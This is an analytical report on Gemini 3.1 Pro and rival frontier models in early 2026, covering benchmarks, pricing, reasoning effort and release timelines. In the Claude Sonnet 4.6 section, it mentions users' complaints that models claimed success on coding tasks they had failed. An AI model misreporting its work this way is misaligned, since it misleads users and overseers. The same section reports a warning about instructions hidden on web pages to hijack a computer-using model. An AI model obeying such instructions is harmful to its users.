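# Gemini 3.1 Pro in the early-2026 frontier model race

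## Frontier models, benchmarks and the state of the race in November 2025

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose AI model from Google DeepMind. It accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files and responds in text. Google released it on 19 February 2026, two weeks after its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model, and many reports said Google had retaken the lead. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), called Google "once again the leader in AI". On its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, the new model scored 4 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much to run.

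The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which also combines many tests. The same model ranked second of 162 on that index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The two indexes therefore disagreed about which model was first. A company's lead in AI can also be judged by customers' choices, which may not match test scores. In a joint statement of January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple, after an evaluation, had found Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its own models.

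### The vocabulary of the race

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and it loses that status as newer models surpass it. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked first of 147 models when it came out in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* now lists it as 59th of 248, with an index score of 153 against a current best of 173.

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists prices of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. At those prices, a 750-word letter, or about 1,000 tokens, would cost less than a fifth of a cent as input, and a reply of the same length would cost about 1.4 cents. Limits on input and output length are also measured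 in tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to 1,048,576 input tokens and produces up to 65,536 output tokens, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, or very roughly 790,000 and 49,000 words.

Many of the tokens a frontier model generates are intermediate reasoning that it writes before its answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how much it writes. A model doesn't need this reasoning to name the day after Tuesday, but if it has to seat twelve guests so that no one sits beside a relative, it does better when it can try several arrangements first. Companies label the settings differently. Anthropic offers low, medium, high and max for Claude Opus 4.6, with high as the default. It recommends medium to customers who find that the model overthinks, since extra reasoning adds cost and delay on simple problems. OpenAI introduced a level called xhigh with GPT-5.2.

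A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and is scored by the share of correct answers. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers. The half-point difference amounts to about one question, which is very weak evidence of which model knows more science.

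An agentic task, by contrast, takes many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller from Paris who has missed a connection in New York, lost a bag, and needs a bed for the night and, for medical reasons, a front-row seat. The model has to rebook the flight, arrange the seat and pursue compensation, and a mistake in the rebooking spoils the later steps. Even if a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if it cannot recover from an error. A model may therefore answer questions very well and still be an unreliable agent.

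A model's test score can change with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and retries. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program will probably score higher if it can run the program, read the error message and try again than if its first repair is final. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 82.1% without tools on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and 88.7% when it could run Python code. OpenAI also disclosed that it had added a short instruction to the prompt to raise performance on a benchmark of customer support for a telecoms company. Developers tune harnesses to particular models as well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the company's engineers adapted the harness of their coding product to its February 2026 model.

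Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, a version customers can use before the company declares the product final. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google explained that it wanted to validate the update and make further progress on agentic work before general availability. Developers could build on the model from the first day, but the February test scores are for the preview version, and Google could still change the model afterwards.

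### When two scores are comparable

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, can be misleading when one model used tools and the other didn't. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.5% of the questions correctly without tools. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5% without tools and 45.5% with web search and Python. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore three points ahead when neither model used tools, though comparing its score with GPT-5.2's higher result would put it eight points behind. Tools raised GPT-5.2's score by eleven points, far more than the gap between the two companies' models.

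Reasoning effort causes the same problem less visibly. OpenAI's results table for GPT-5.2 compares the new model at xhigh with GPT-5.1 at high, because those were the highest settings each model offered. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples, the score rose from 17.6% to 52.9%. Some of that rise may come from a better model and some from longer reasoning, but readers can't separate the two from the table. The labels also aren't comparable across companies, since nobody has defined Google's "high" and Anthropic's "high" as the same amount of text. Some rankings omit the setting. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes this omission for several February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

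The number of attempts allowed per task can change a model's score. If a model solves any given task with probability p, and a task counts as solved when at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.5 scores 50% with one attempt, 75% with two and about 94% with four. A stronger model with p = 0.6 scores 60% with one attempt, so it would appear weaker than the first model with two, although it would score 84% if it also had two. Real gains are usually smaller than the formula implies, because a model that misreads a puzzle once is likely to misread it again. In the extreme case, where a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing.

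Google announced a score of 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in Python software, but Epoch AI lists 73%. Differences in the test set-up most likely explain the gap. A lead of two or three points between models tested by different organisations is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the test conditions are known to match.

### Google's position in November 2025

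OpenAI has led the field for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared. Its GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for about two weeks in April 2025, until OpenAI released o3. OpenAI's models then led the index for seven months.

Google's standing before November varied a good deal between rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent more than six months at the top of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On the Artificial Analysis index, which is based on tests, Google stood ninth with the same model, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and MiniMax, VentureBeat reported.

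Gemini 3 Pro brought the two kinds of ranking together. Google launched it in preview on 18 November 2025 and put it into the Gemini app, its developer tools and, for the first time on a launch day, its search engine. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025), in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, reported first place on LMArena with an Elo rating of 1501. Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between two of them predicts how often one model beats the other: under the standard formula, a gap of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis also moved Google from ninth to first, with a score of 73 against 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stated that Google had the most intelligent model for the first time. (That 73 does not compare with the 57 that Gemini 3.1 Pro received in February 2026, because the two scores come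 from different versions of the index.)

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 drew the most attention. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scored 17.6%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition built around the benchmark, says that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task. Google also reported 45.1% for Deep Think, its slower and more expensive reasoning mode, which it held back for further safety testing. The newsletter article *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, treated these scores as the clearest sign that Gemini 3 was something new, and said that Gemini 3 Pro scored two times as high as other models and Deep Think three times as high. Both figures are generous, since the ratios to GPT-5.1's score are about 1.8 and 2.6. Deep Think also used code execution, so its ratio is not a like-for-like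 comparison. The gain was still large on a test that had been hard for every model, but the best score in Epoch AI's records is now 96%.

Gemini 3 Pro led on most of the prominent tests, but its results on agentic tasks were more mixed. It ranked first on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and Google reported a score of 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But in Epoch AI's comparison, Anthropic's seven-week-old Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products such as spreadsheets and presentations, with 43% to Gemini's 40%. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, Claude scored 2% and Gemini 1%, so neither could yet do a freelancer's job.

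Competitors nonetheless took the launch seriously. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told employees to postpone advertising in ChatGPT and concentrate on improving the models, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model as Race With Google Heats Up* (2025), described the company as "once the undisputed leader". Cai, who covered the Gemini 3 launch for Reuters, wrote that the model kept Google at the forefront "on paper", but that the race had increasingly moved from benchmarks to products that make money.

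Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index for 23 days. The most powerful version of GPT-5.2 then passed it, scoring 155.1 points to Gemini's 153.1, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to March 2026

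The dates for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 come from Epoch AI's data. The other dates below come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude models and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* for the February release.

- 18 November 2025: Google releases Gemini 3 Pro in preview.
- 24 November 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5.
- 11 December 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.2.
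- 17 December 2025: Google releases Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same series.
- 12 January 2026: Apple and Google announce that the next Apple Foundation Models, which will help power Siri, will build on Gemini.
- 5 February 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other work on a computer.
- Week before 19 February 2026: Google releases a major update to Deep Think.
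- 17 February 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- 19 February 2026: Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview.
- 5 March 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4.

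## What Google released on 19 February 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an update of Gemini 3 Pro, which was then three months old. Google kept the same price and the same limits on input and output length. It released the model to consumers, software developers and companies on the same day.

### Inputs, outputs and access

Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to about a million tokens of input, enough for a whole code repository. Google also sets limits for particular kinds of file, such as about 8.4 hours of audio or 45 minutes of video with sound. The model outputs text, including code, and Google's launch demonstrations used code it had written. In one, the model wrote a dashboard that follows the International Space Station's orbit, and in another, a 3D flock of starlings that users steer with their hands. Google picked these examples, so they are evidence of what the model can do but not of how often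 it succeeds.

Consumers could use the model in the Gemini app and in NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a collection of documents. Only subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans could use it in NotebookLM, and they also had higher usage limits in the Gemini app. Developers could call the model from their own programs through the Gemini API, and companies could use it through two Google Cloud services, Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise.

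Access on the first day was unreliable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) waited 104 seconds for a reply to the word "hi", and several of his other tests ended in error messages about high demand. He attributed this to temporary launch-day problems. Artificial Analysis, which had access before the release, measured an average of 114 tokens per second, among the fastest of the leading models.

Google promised general availability "soon", but in August 2026 it still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a public preview. By then Google had shut down the model's direct predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, so developers who had built on Gemini 3 Pro had to move to another model.

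### Price

Google charges developers $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for requests with up to 200,000 input tokens. For requests with more input, the rates are $4 and $18. These higher rates apply to every input and output token in the request, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

Suppose a law firm sends the model a set of court records and receives 10,000 tokens in return. The cost depends heavily on which side of the boundary the records fall:

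| Input tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 | $0.38 | $0.12 | $0.50 |
| 210,000 | $0.84 | $0.18 | $1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | $4.00 | $0.18 | $4.18 |

The request in the second row contains about 15,000 more words of records than the one in the first row and costs twice as much. If Google charged the higher rate only on input tokens beyond 200,000, the second request would cost $0.56. The firm could split the records into two requests, each with 105,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, for $0.54 in total, but the model would process the halves separately and could miss a contradiction between them.

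Storing records with Google can make repeated questions about them cheaper. Google charges a tenth of the normal input price each time the model reads stored input, plus $4.50 per million tokens per hour for storage. For the 190,000-token file, an hour of storage costs about 86 cents and each further question saves about 34 cents, so the firm saves money only if it asks at least three further questions in that hour.

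The output price covers the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its answer. A 500-token answer that follows 9,500 tokens of reasoning costs as much as a 10,000-token answer with no reasoning. Developers can set reasoning effort to low, medium or high (the default). But Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes these levels as relative allowances, not guaranteed token counts, so the cost of a single request is hard to predict.

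### Deep Think and the version number

On 12 February, a week before the release, Google updated Deep Think. The announcement, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, does not mention a 3.1 model. Google connected the update to Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, when it described the model as "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro" and puts the 3.1 label on the February test results. Ultra subscribers and some researchers with early access had therefore probably been using the new model for a week before Google named it.

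Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting, not a separate model. The "breakthroughs" in Google's sentence came from this slower mode. The mathematician Lisa Carbone used it to review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed. A laboratory at Duke University used it to design a recipe for growing thin crystal films. Google did not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same foundation, could reproduce either result at its ordinary settings.

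Li's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for 'complex problem-solving'* pointed out that the number 3.1 was a change for Google, which had numbered its mid-generation updates ".5" in the previous two generations. Google didn't explain the change in its announcement. VentureBeat interpreted it to mean that Google thought the update too large for another dated preview of Gemini 3 Pro but too small for a new generation, and that it planned smaller and more frequent releases. Techzine's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro, an LLM for complex reasoning* argued that an update with a gain of this size would once have been given a completely new number.

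VentureBeat's prediction about release frequency has held up. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 Flash in July and 3.7 Flash in August. These models are smaller than the Pro line, but they came only one or two months apart, and Google had moved on to Gemini 4 by the autumn.

### What Google disclosed about how it made the model

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has entries for the model's dependencies, architecture, training data, hardware and software. All five contain the same sentence, that Gemini 3.1 Pro "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", and four refer the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for details. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the new card "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

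The older card describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, include many groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. Google can therefore make the model very large without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each token.

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own chips. The training data included web documents, code, images, audio, video, licensed material, data from users of Google's products and text written by other AI models. A later stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores highly. This stage's data included multi-step reasoning problems and mathematical proofs.

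Google did not disclose the size of Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of experts in each, or the share of experts used for each token. It also did not disclose how it turned Gemini 3 Pro into Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would help most in explaining the higher scores. *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists parameter count, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Google kept the original model and trained it further:

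- Google described Gemini 3 Pro as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. It made no such statement about Gemini 3.1 Pro, and named Gemini 3 Pro as its basis.
- Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the date after which their training data contains little or nothing about the world. A model trained from scratch in late 2025 would probably have a later one.
- On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, the two models gave a similar share of correct answers. The new model was much less likely to guess when it didn't know, with a rate of wrong guesses of 50% against 88%. Further training could easily produce that pattern, since it can change when a model answers without adding many facts.

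None of this identifies the method. VentureBeat argued that reinforcement learning had played a central part, because the largest gains came on puzzles, programming and agentic tasks, where a computer can easily check success. This is plausible, and Google had used the technique on Gemini 3 Pro, but it is an inference from the scores. VentureBeat also wrote that Google's blog post credited lessons and techniques from the Deep Think series. In the launch announcement, however, Google says only that the new model underlies the Deep Think update, which leaves open whether anything learned from Deep Think went into the model's training.

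The size of the model is equally uncertain. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors because it answered more factual questions correctly, and larger models tend to recall more facts. This correlation holds across many models, but a company can also improve recall with better data, so a model's recall isn't enough to determine its size.

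### Token use compared with Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored significantly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It generated about 57 million output tokens on the index's ten tests, about a million (roughly 2%) more than Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis therefore found little sign that the improvement came from longer reasoning, which would have made each request more expensive for customers.

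Running the tests cost $892, which is $72 or about 9% more than for Gemini 3 Pro. The increase is small, but proportionally larger than the rise in token count. A million extra output tokens cost only about $12 at Google's price, so most of the increase probably came from input. In an agentic task, the model rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, so a model that takes more steps uses more input tokens even if it writes no more.

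*Gemini Takes the Lead* concluded that the gains came more from a better model than from extra computation while answering. That is the most natural reading for these ten tests. It also casts some doubt on VentureBeat's description of the new "high" setting as a miniature Deep Think and the new "medium" as similar to the old "high". If the default setting now made the model reason for much longer, the total should have risen by more than 2%.

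However, a token total over ten tests can hide longer reasoning on hard problems and shorter reasoning on easy ones. The ten tests don't include ARC-AGI-2, so the count doesn't show how much reasoning went into the 77.1% score that Google advertised. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, since Google could have made the model activate more experts for each one. The new model ran slightly slower, by about 10 tokens per second, but server load could explain a difference of that size. The count also excludes training, and Google may have used a great deal of computing power to improve the model at that stage.

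Google's developer documentation advertised "improved token efficiency". Artificial Analysis's figures show that the model achieved more with about the same number of tokens, but not that it needs fewer. *Introducing Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) includes several customer endorsements, among them one from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. JetBrains reported an improvement of up to 15% over its best runs with Gemini 3 Pro, with fewer output tokens. The two findings can both be right, since JetBrains tested the model on its own tasks, but endorsements selected by Google are weaker evidence than a test that covers every model.

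### Google's claims and the regained crown

In its announcement, Google was fairly modest about Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank, calling it "a step forward in core reasoning" and "a smarter, more capable baseline for complex problem-solving". It compared the model with Gemini 3 Pro and named no competitor. In the model card, Google describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks.

Google's boldest claim in the announcement was that the model's ARC-AGI-2 score represented "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". The score was 77.1%, about two and a half times 3 Pro's 31.1%. But one set of puzzles doesn't measure reasoning in general, and Google's other published results rose by much smaller proportions. Li put the phrase in quotation marks, while VentureBeat repeated it as fact.

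The talk of crowns came from the press. VentureBeat wrote that Google had briefly taken "the crown" with Gemini 3 Pro and was now "back to retake the throne". It called the new model the most powerful in the world, citing Artificial Analysis, which announced a new leader in AI in its own headline. Within a day, both had presented a four-point lead on one index as a lead in AI as a whole. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* was more reserved, noting that "benchmarks are just that: benchmarks".

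## The rival models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In a table on its product page for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic designed these models mainly for long tasks, such as repairing a large program or building a company's budget in a spreadsheet.

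### GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's code red

Sam Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025 was more about ChatGPT as a product than about test scores. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), citing the news site The Information, quotes him as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." Besides advertising, the memo delayed work on autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had counted on several of the delayed projects for revenue and needed them to meet its goal of breaking even by 2030. Altman therefore accepted a financial cost to move staff and computing power to ChatGPT.

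ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so the gap was probably wider than 150 million.

The memo also promised a new reasoning model for the following week, one that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that it was not a direct response to Google and had been in development for many months. Fortune (2025) reported that some customers had already tested it for several weeks. A working version therefore existed before the memo. Simo's account of the model's development is convincing, since nobody trains a frontier model in ten days, but OpenAI may still have brought the release date forward. Simo conceded that the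 code red had helped with the release. On launch day Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, The Standard reported.

OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as its most advanced model "for professional work and long-running agents", so the delay to agents in Altman's memo seems to have applied to separate products rather than the main model's ability to carry out long tasks. OpenAI sold three versions: Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for harder work, and Pro for problems where a better answer justifies a longer wait and a higher price. Pro cost twelve times as much per token as Thinking.

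GPT-5.2's ordinary price per token was 40% higher than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI argued that customers could still pay less for work of a given quality, because GPT-5.2 needed fewer tokens to produce it. A customer would break even if the model used about 29% fewer tokens. OpenAI said it had found such savings on several agentic tests but gave no figures in the announcement.

OpenAI put GDPval first among the results. In this test, expert judges compare a model's work with a human professional's, without a fixed answer key, on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, and OpenAI described this as performance at or above the level of a human expert. Much of that score came from ties, as the model clearly won only 49.8% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so the rise from 38.8% is not due to the model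 alone. The tasks are also "well-specified", so they don't test the ability to find out what a client wants, which is a difficult part of many jobs.

OpenAI next listed a score of 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 50.8% for GPT-5.1. The benchmark resembles the older SWE-bench Verified but covers four programming languages instead of one.

OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.2 gave answers with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1. That figure comes from a test in which the models could search the web, where the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%.

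OpenAI's announcement gives no maximum input length for GPT-5.2, but the company published tests with up to about 262,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. In these tests, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. GPT-5.2 Thinking was almost perfect with four requests. With eight, it scored 77.0% on the longest inputs, compared with 29.6% for GPT-5.1. A lawyer who gives the model eight similar drafts of a contract could therefore get a clause from the wrong draft.

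Apart from the xhigh effort setting, the main new feature for developers was compaction, which lets a model keep working when its input limit would normally stop it. For example, if a model has read forty files while looking for a bug, compaction replaces that record with a shorter one, which might keep the finding that the bug is in the login code and drop the text of the other files. This makes room for more steps, but the model may have to reopen a file if it later needs a detail that was dropped.

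### Two launches on 5 February

*OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Both companies claimed the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's 77.3% superseded Anthropic's claim almost at once, but OpenAI had used its own harness. Google's table puts the two models less than a point apart on a common harness.

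Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as an upgrade of its smartest model, saying it planned better, worked more reliably in large codebases and was better at finding its own mistakes. The company also emphasized office work, including financial analysis, research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations. ITPro's *Anthropic reveals Claude Opus 4.6* described the aim as finishing long, complex business tasks in a single attempt. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

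Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model to accept a million tokens of input. Anthropic offered this length in beta, only on its own developer platform. For requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. A request with a million tokens of court records and a 10,000-token reply would cost about $10.38 with Opus 4.6 and $4.18 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's table lists million-token input as "Not supported" for both Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcements. Google may have excluded beta features, but it doesn't explain the label in the table.

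Models can accept long inputs without using them well. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a million-token version of the test with eight nearly identical requests, while its older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. The gap suggests that customers who had given up on million-token inputs with Sonnet 4.5 had reason to try again with Opus 4.6.

Developers using Anthropic's models previously had to switch extended reasoning on or off. With adaptive thinking, the model adjusts the amount of reasoning to the apparent difficulty of each request, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. A developer could then use the same reasoning mode for a program that sends both simple and difficult questions. The effort setting still affected how selective the model was about when to reason at length.

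Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code, its coding tool. A user can start several agents that work in parallel and coordinate among themselves. Anthropic recommended this for independent tasks that mostly involve reading, such as reviewing a codebase. Agents that edit the same file at the same time may overwrite each other's changes. Opus 4.6 also gained its own form of compaction, in beta.

Besides Terminal-Bench, Anthropic opened with Opus 4.6's results on Humanity's Last Exam, where it claimed first place among frontier models, and GDPval-AA, an Elo-rated version of the office-work test. On GDPval-AA, Opus 4.6 scored about 144 points above GPT-5.2 and 190 above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Under the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to GPT-5.2's about 70% of the time. For a business customer, the GDPval-AA result was the strongest of Anthropic's opening claims,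 because it concerns finished work and the margin is large. Opus 4.6 also took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. Anthropic now lists Opus 4.6 as a legacy model and suggests Claude Opus 5.5 for most work, at a lower price of $4 and $20, according to Dubach (2026).

GPT-5.3-Codex is named after Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.2 for general work and a separate GPT-5.2-Codex for programming. The new model combined the abilities of both and ran 25% faster. OpenAI wanted it to go beyond writing code to "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer", including slide presentations and data analysis.

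The main new feature let users steer the model during a task. In the Codex app, the model reports its progress and decisions while it works, and the user can ask questions or change its direction without starting again. This matters most on long tasks, where a misunderstanding in the first ten minutes can waste several hours. In one demonstration, OpenAI had the model build two video games over millions of tokens with generic follow-up instructions such as "fix the bug". OpenAI chose the demonstration itself, and the announcement does not include a success rate for projects of that length.

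OpenAI's four leading results for GPT-5.3-Codex point to very uneven progress:

- On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 56.8%, which OpenAI called a new industry high. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 56.4%.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its 77.3% compared with 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary software through images of the screen, it scored 64.7% against 38.2%. People score about 72%.
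- On GDPval, it scored 70.9%, the same as GPT-5.2.

The model had become much better at operating a computer, but was hardly better at fixing code in a repository and no better at office work as GDPval measures it. Even so, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. The Terminal-Bench score best supports that belief, though the harness accounts for part of the score.

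OpenAI also called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions to find faults in the training run, manage the release and analyse test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated, because some other software companies already used AI for similar jobs. OpenAI's examples support that view, since its researchers and engineers ran the project and used the model as a tool. They did report that it had sped up their work considerably.

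### Why Google's table has so little on GPT-5.3-Codex

Google's table has 20 rows of results, but GPT-5.3-Codex has a score in only three. When Google published the table on 19 February, OpenAI had released the model only to paying ChatGPT users, through the Codex app and related tools, and had promised API access "soon". OpenAI's *Changelog* dates API access to 24 February, five days after Google's launch.

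OpenAI said it was working to enable API access to GPT-5.3-Codex "safely". It had classified the model as its first with high capability in cybersecurity, and warned that its systems might automatically send some risky requests to GPT-5.2 instead. Security concerns probably contributed to the delay in API access, although OpenAI did not say so directly.

The lack of API access to GPT-5.3-Codex would have left Google with few scores to use. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the method behind the Deep Think results published a week before Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google used the scores that rival developers reported where it could, and otherwise ran some of the tests itself through the rivals' official APIs. If it followed the same method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it could only use published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex.

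OpenAI had published six scores for the model, and only two were for tests in Google's table: SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 with OpenAI's own harness. Google included both. The third score in the table, for Terminal-Bench with a common harness, does not come from OpenAI's announcement, and Google's page does not name its source.

Lack of API access probably doesn't explain all the blanks. Google also left some for Opus 4.6, which had been available through an API for two weeks, so it evidently didn't run every test that lacked a score. Running these tests can also be difficult. For the Deep Think comparison, Google dropped one set of GPT-5.2 results because connections to OpenAI's API kept timing out, and some Claude results because the model had returned empty answers.

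There is little sign that Google was hiding a strong competitor, since both of the scores it copied from OpenAI are higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the same benchmarks. But because of the missing scores, Google compared its new model on most tests with GPT-5.2, which was ten weeks old, rather than with OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. Sonnet is the middle size in the Claude range, below Opus. The new version kept its predecessor's starting price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was 60% of the price of Opus 4.6. Like Opus, it accepted a million tokens of input in beta. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes it as a full upgrade for coding, computer use, office work and design. Anthropic made it the default model for users of its free plan and its cheaper Pro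 plan, so it was likely to reach far more people than Opus.

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that users in early Claude Code tests preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time, and to Opus 4.5, its best model three months earlier, 59% of the time. They complained less often that the model made code needlessly complicated or claimed success when it had failed. These preferences come from real programming sessions, but Anthropic collected them itself and did not report how many people took part.

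Anthropic wrote most about computer use. Many companies depend on old programs that have no API, so an AI model can use them only as an employee would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. For example, an insurer might want a model to copy claim details from an email into such a program. One of Anthropic's customers reported that the model scored 94% on the customer's own insurance benchmark, the best result it had seen for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still behind the most skilled human users. It also warned that attackers can hide instructions on a web page, hoping the model will follow them.

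Sonnet 4.6 gave an example of longer-term planning in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI models run competing businesses and try to make the most profit. It spent far more than its competitors on capacity for the first ten simulated months, then switched to making a profit and finished well ahead. However, one successful strategy in a simulation is weak evidence about how the model would manage a real company.

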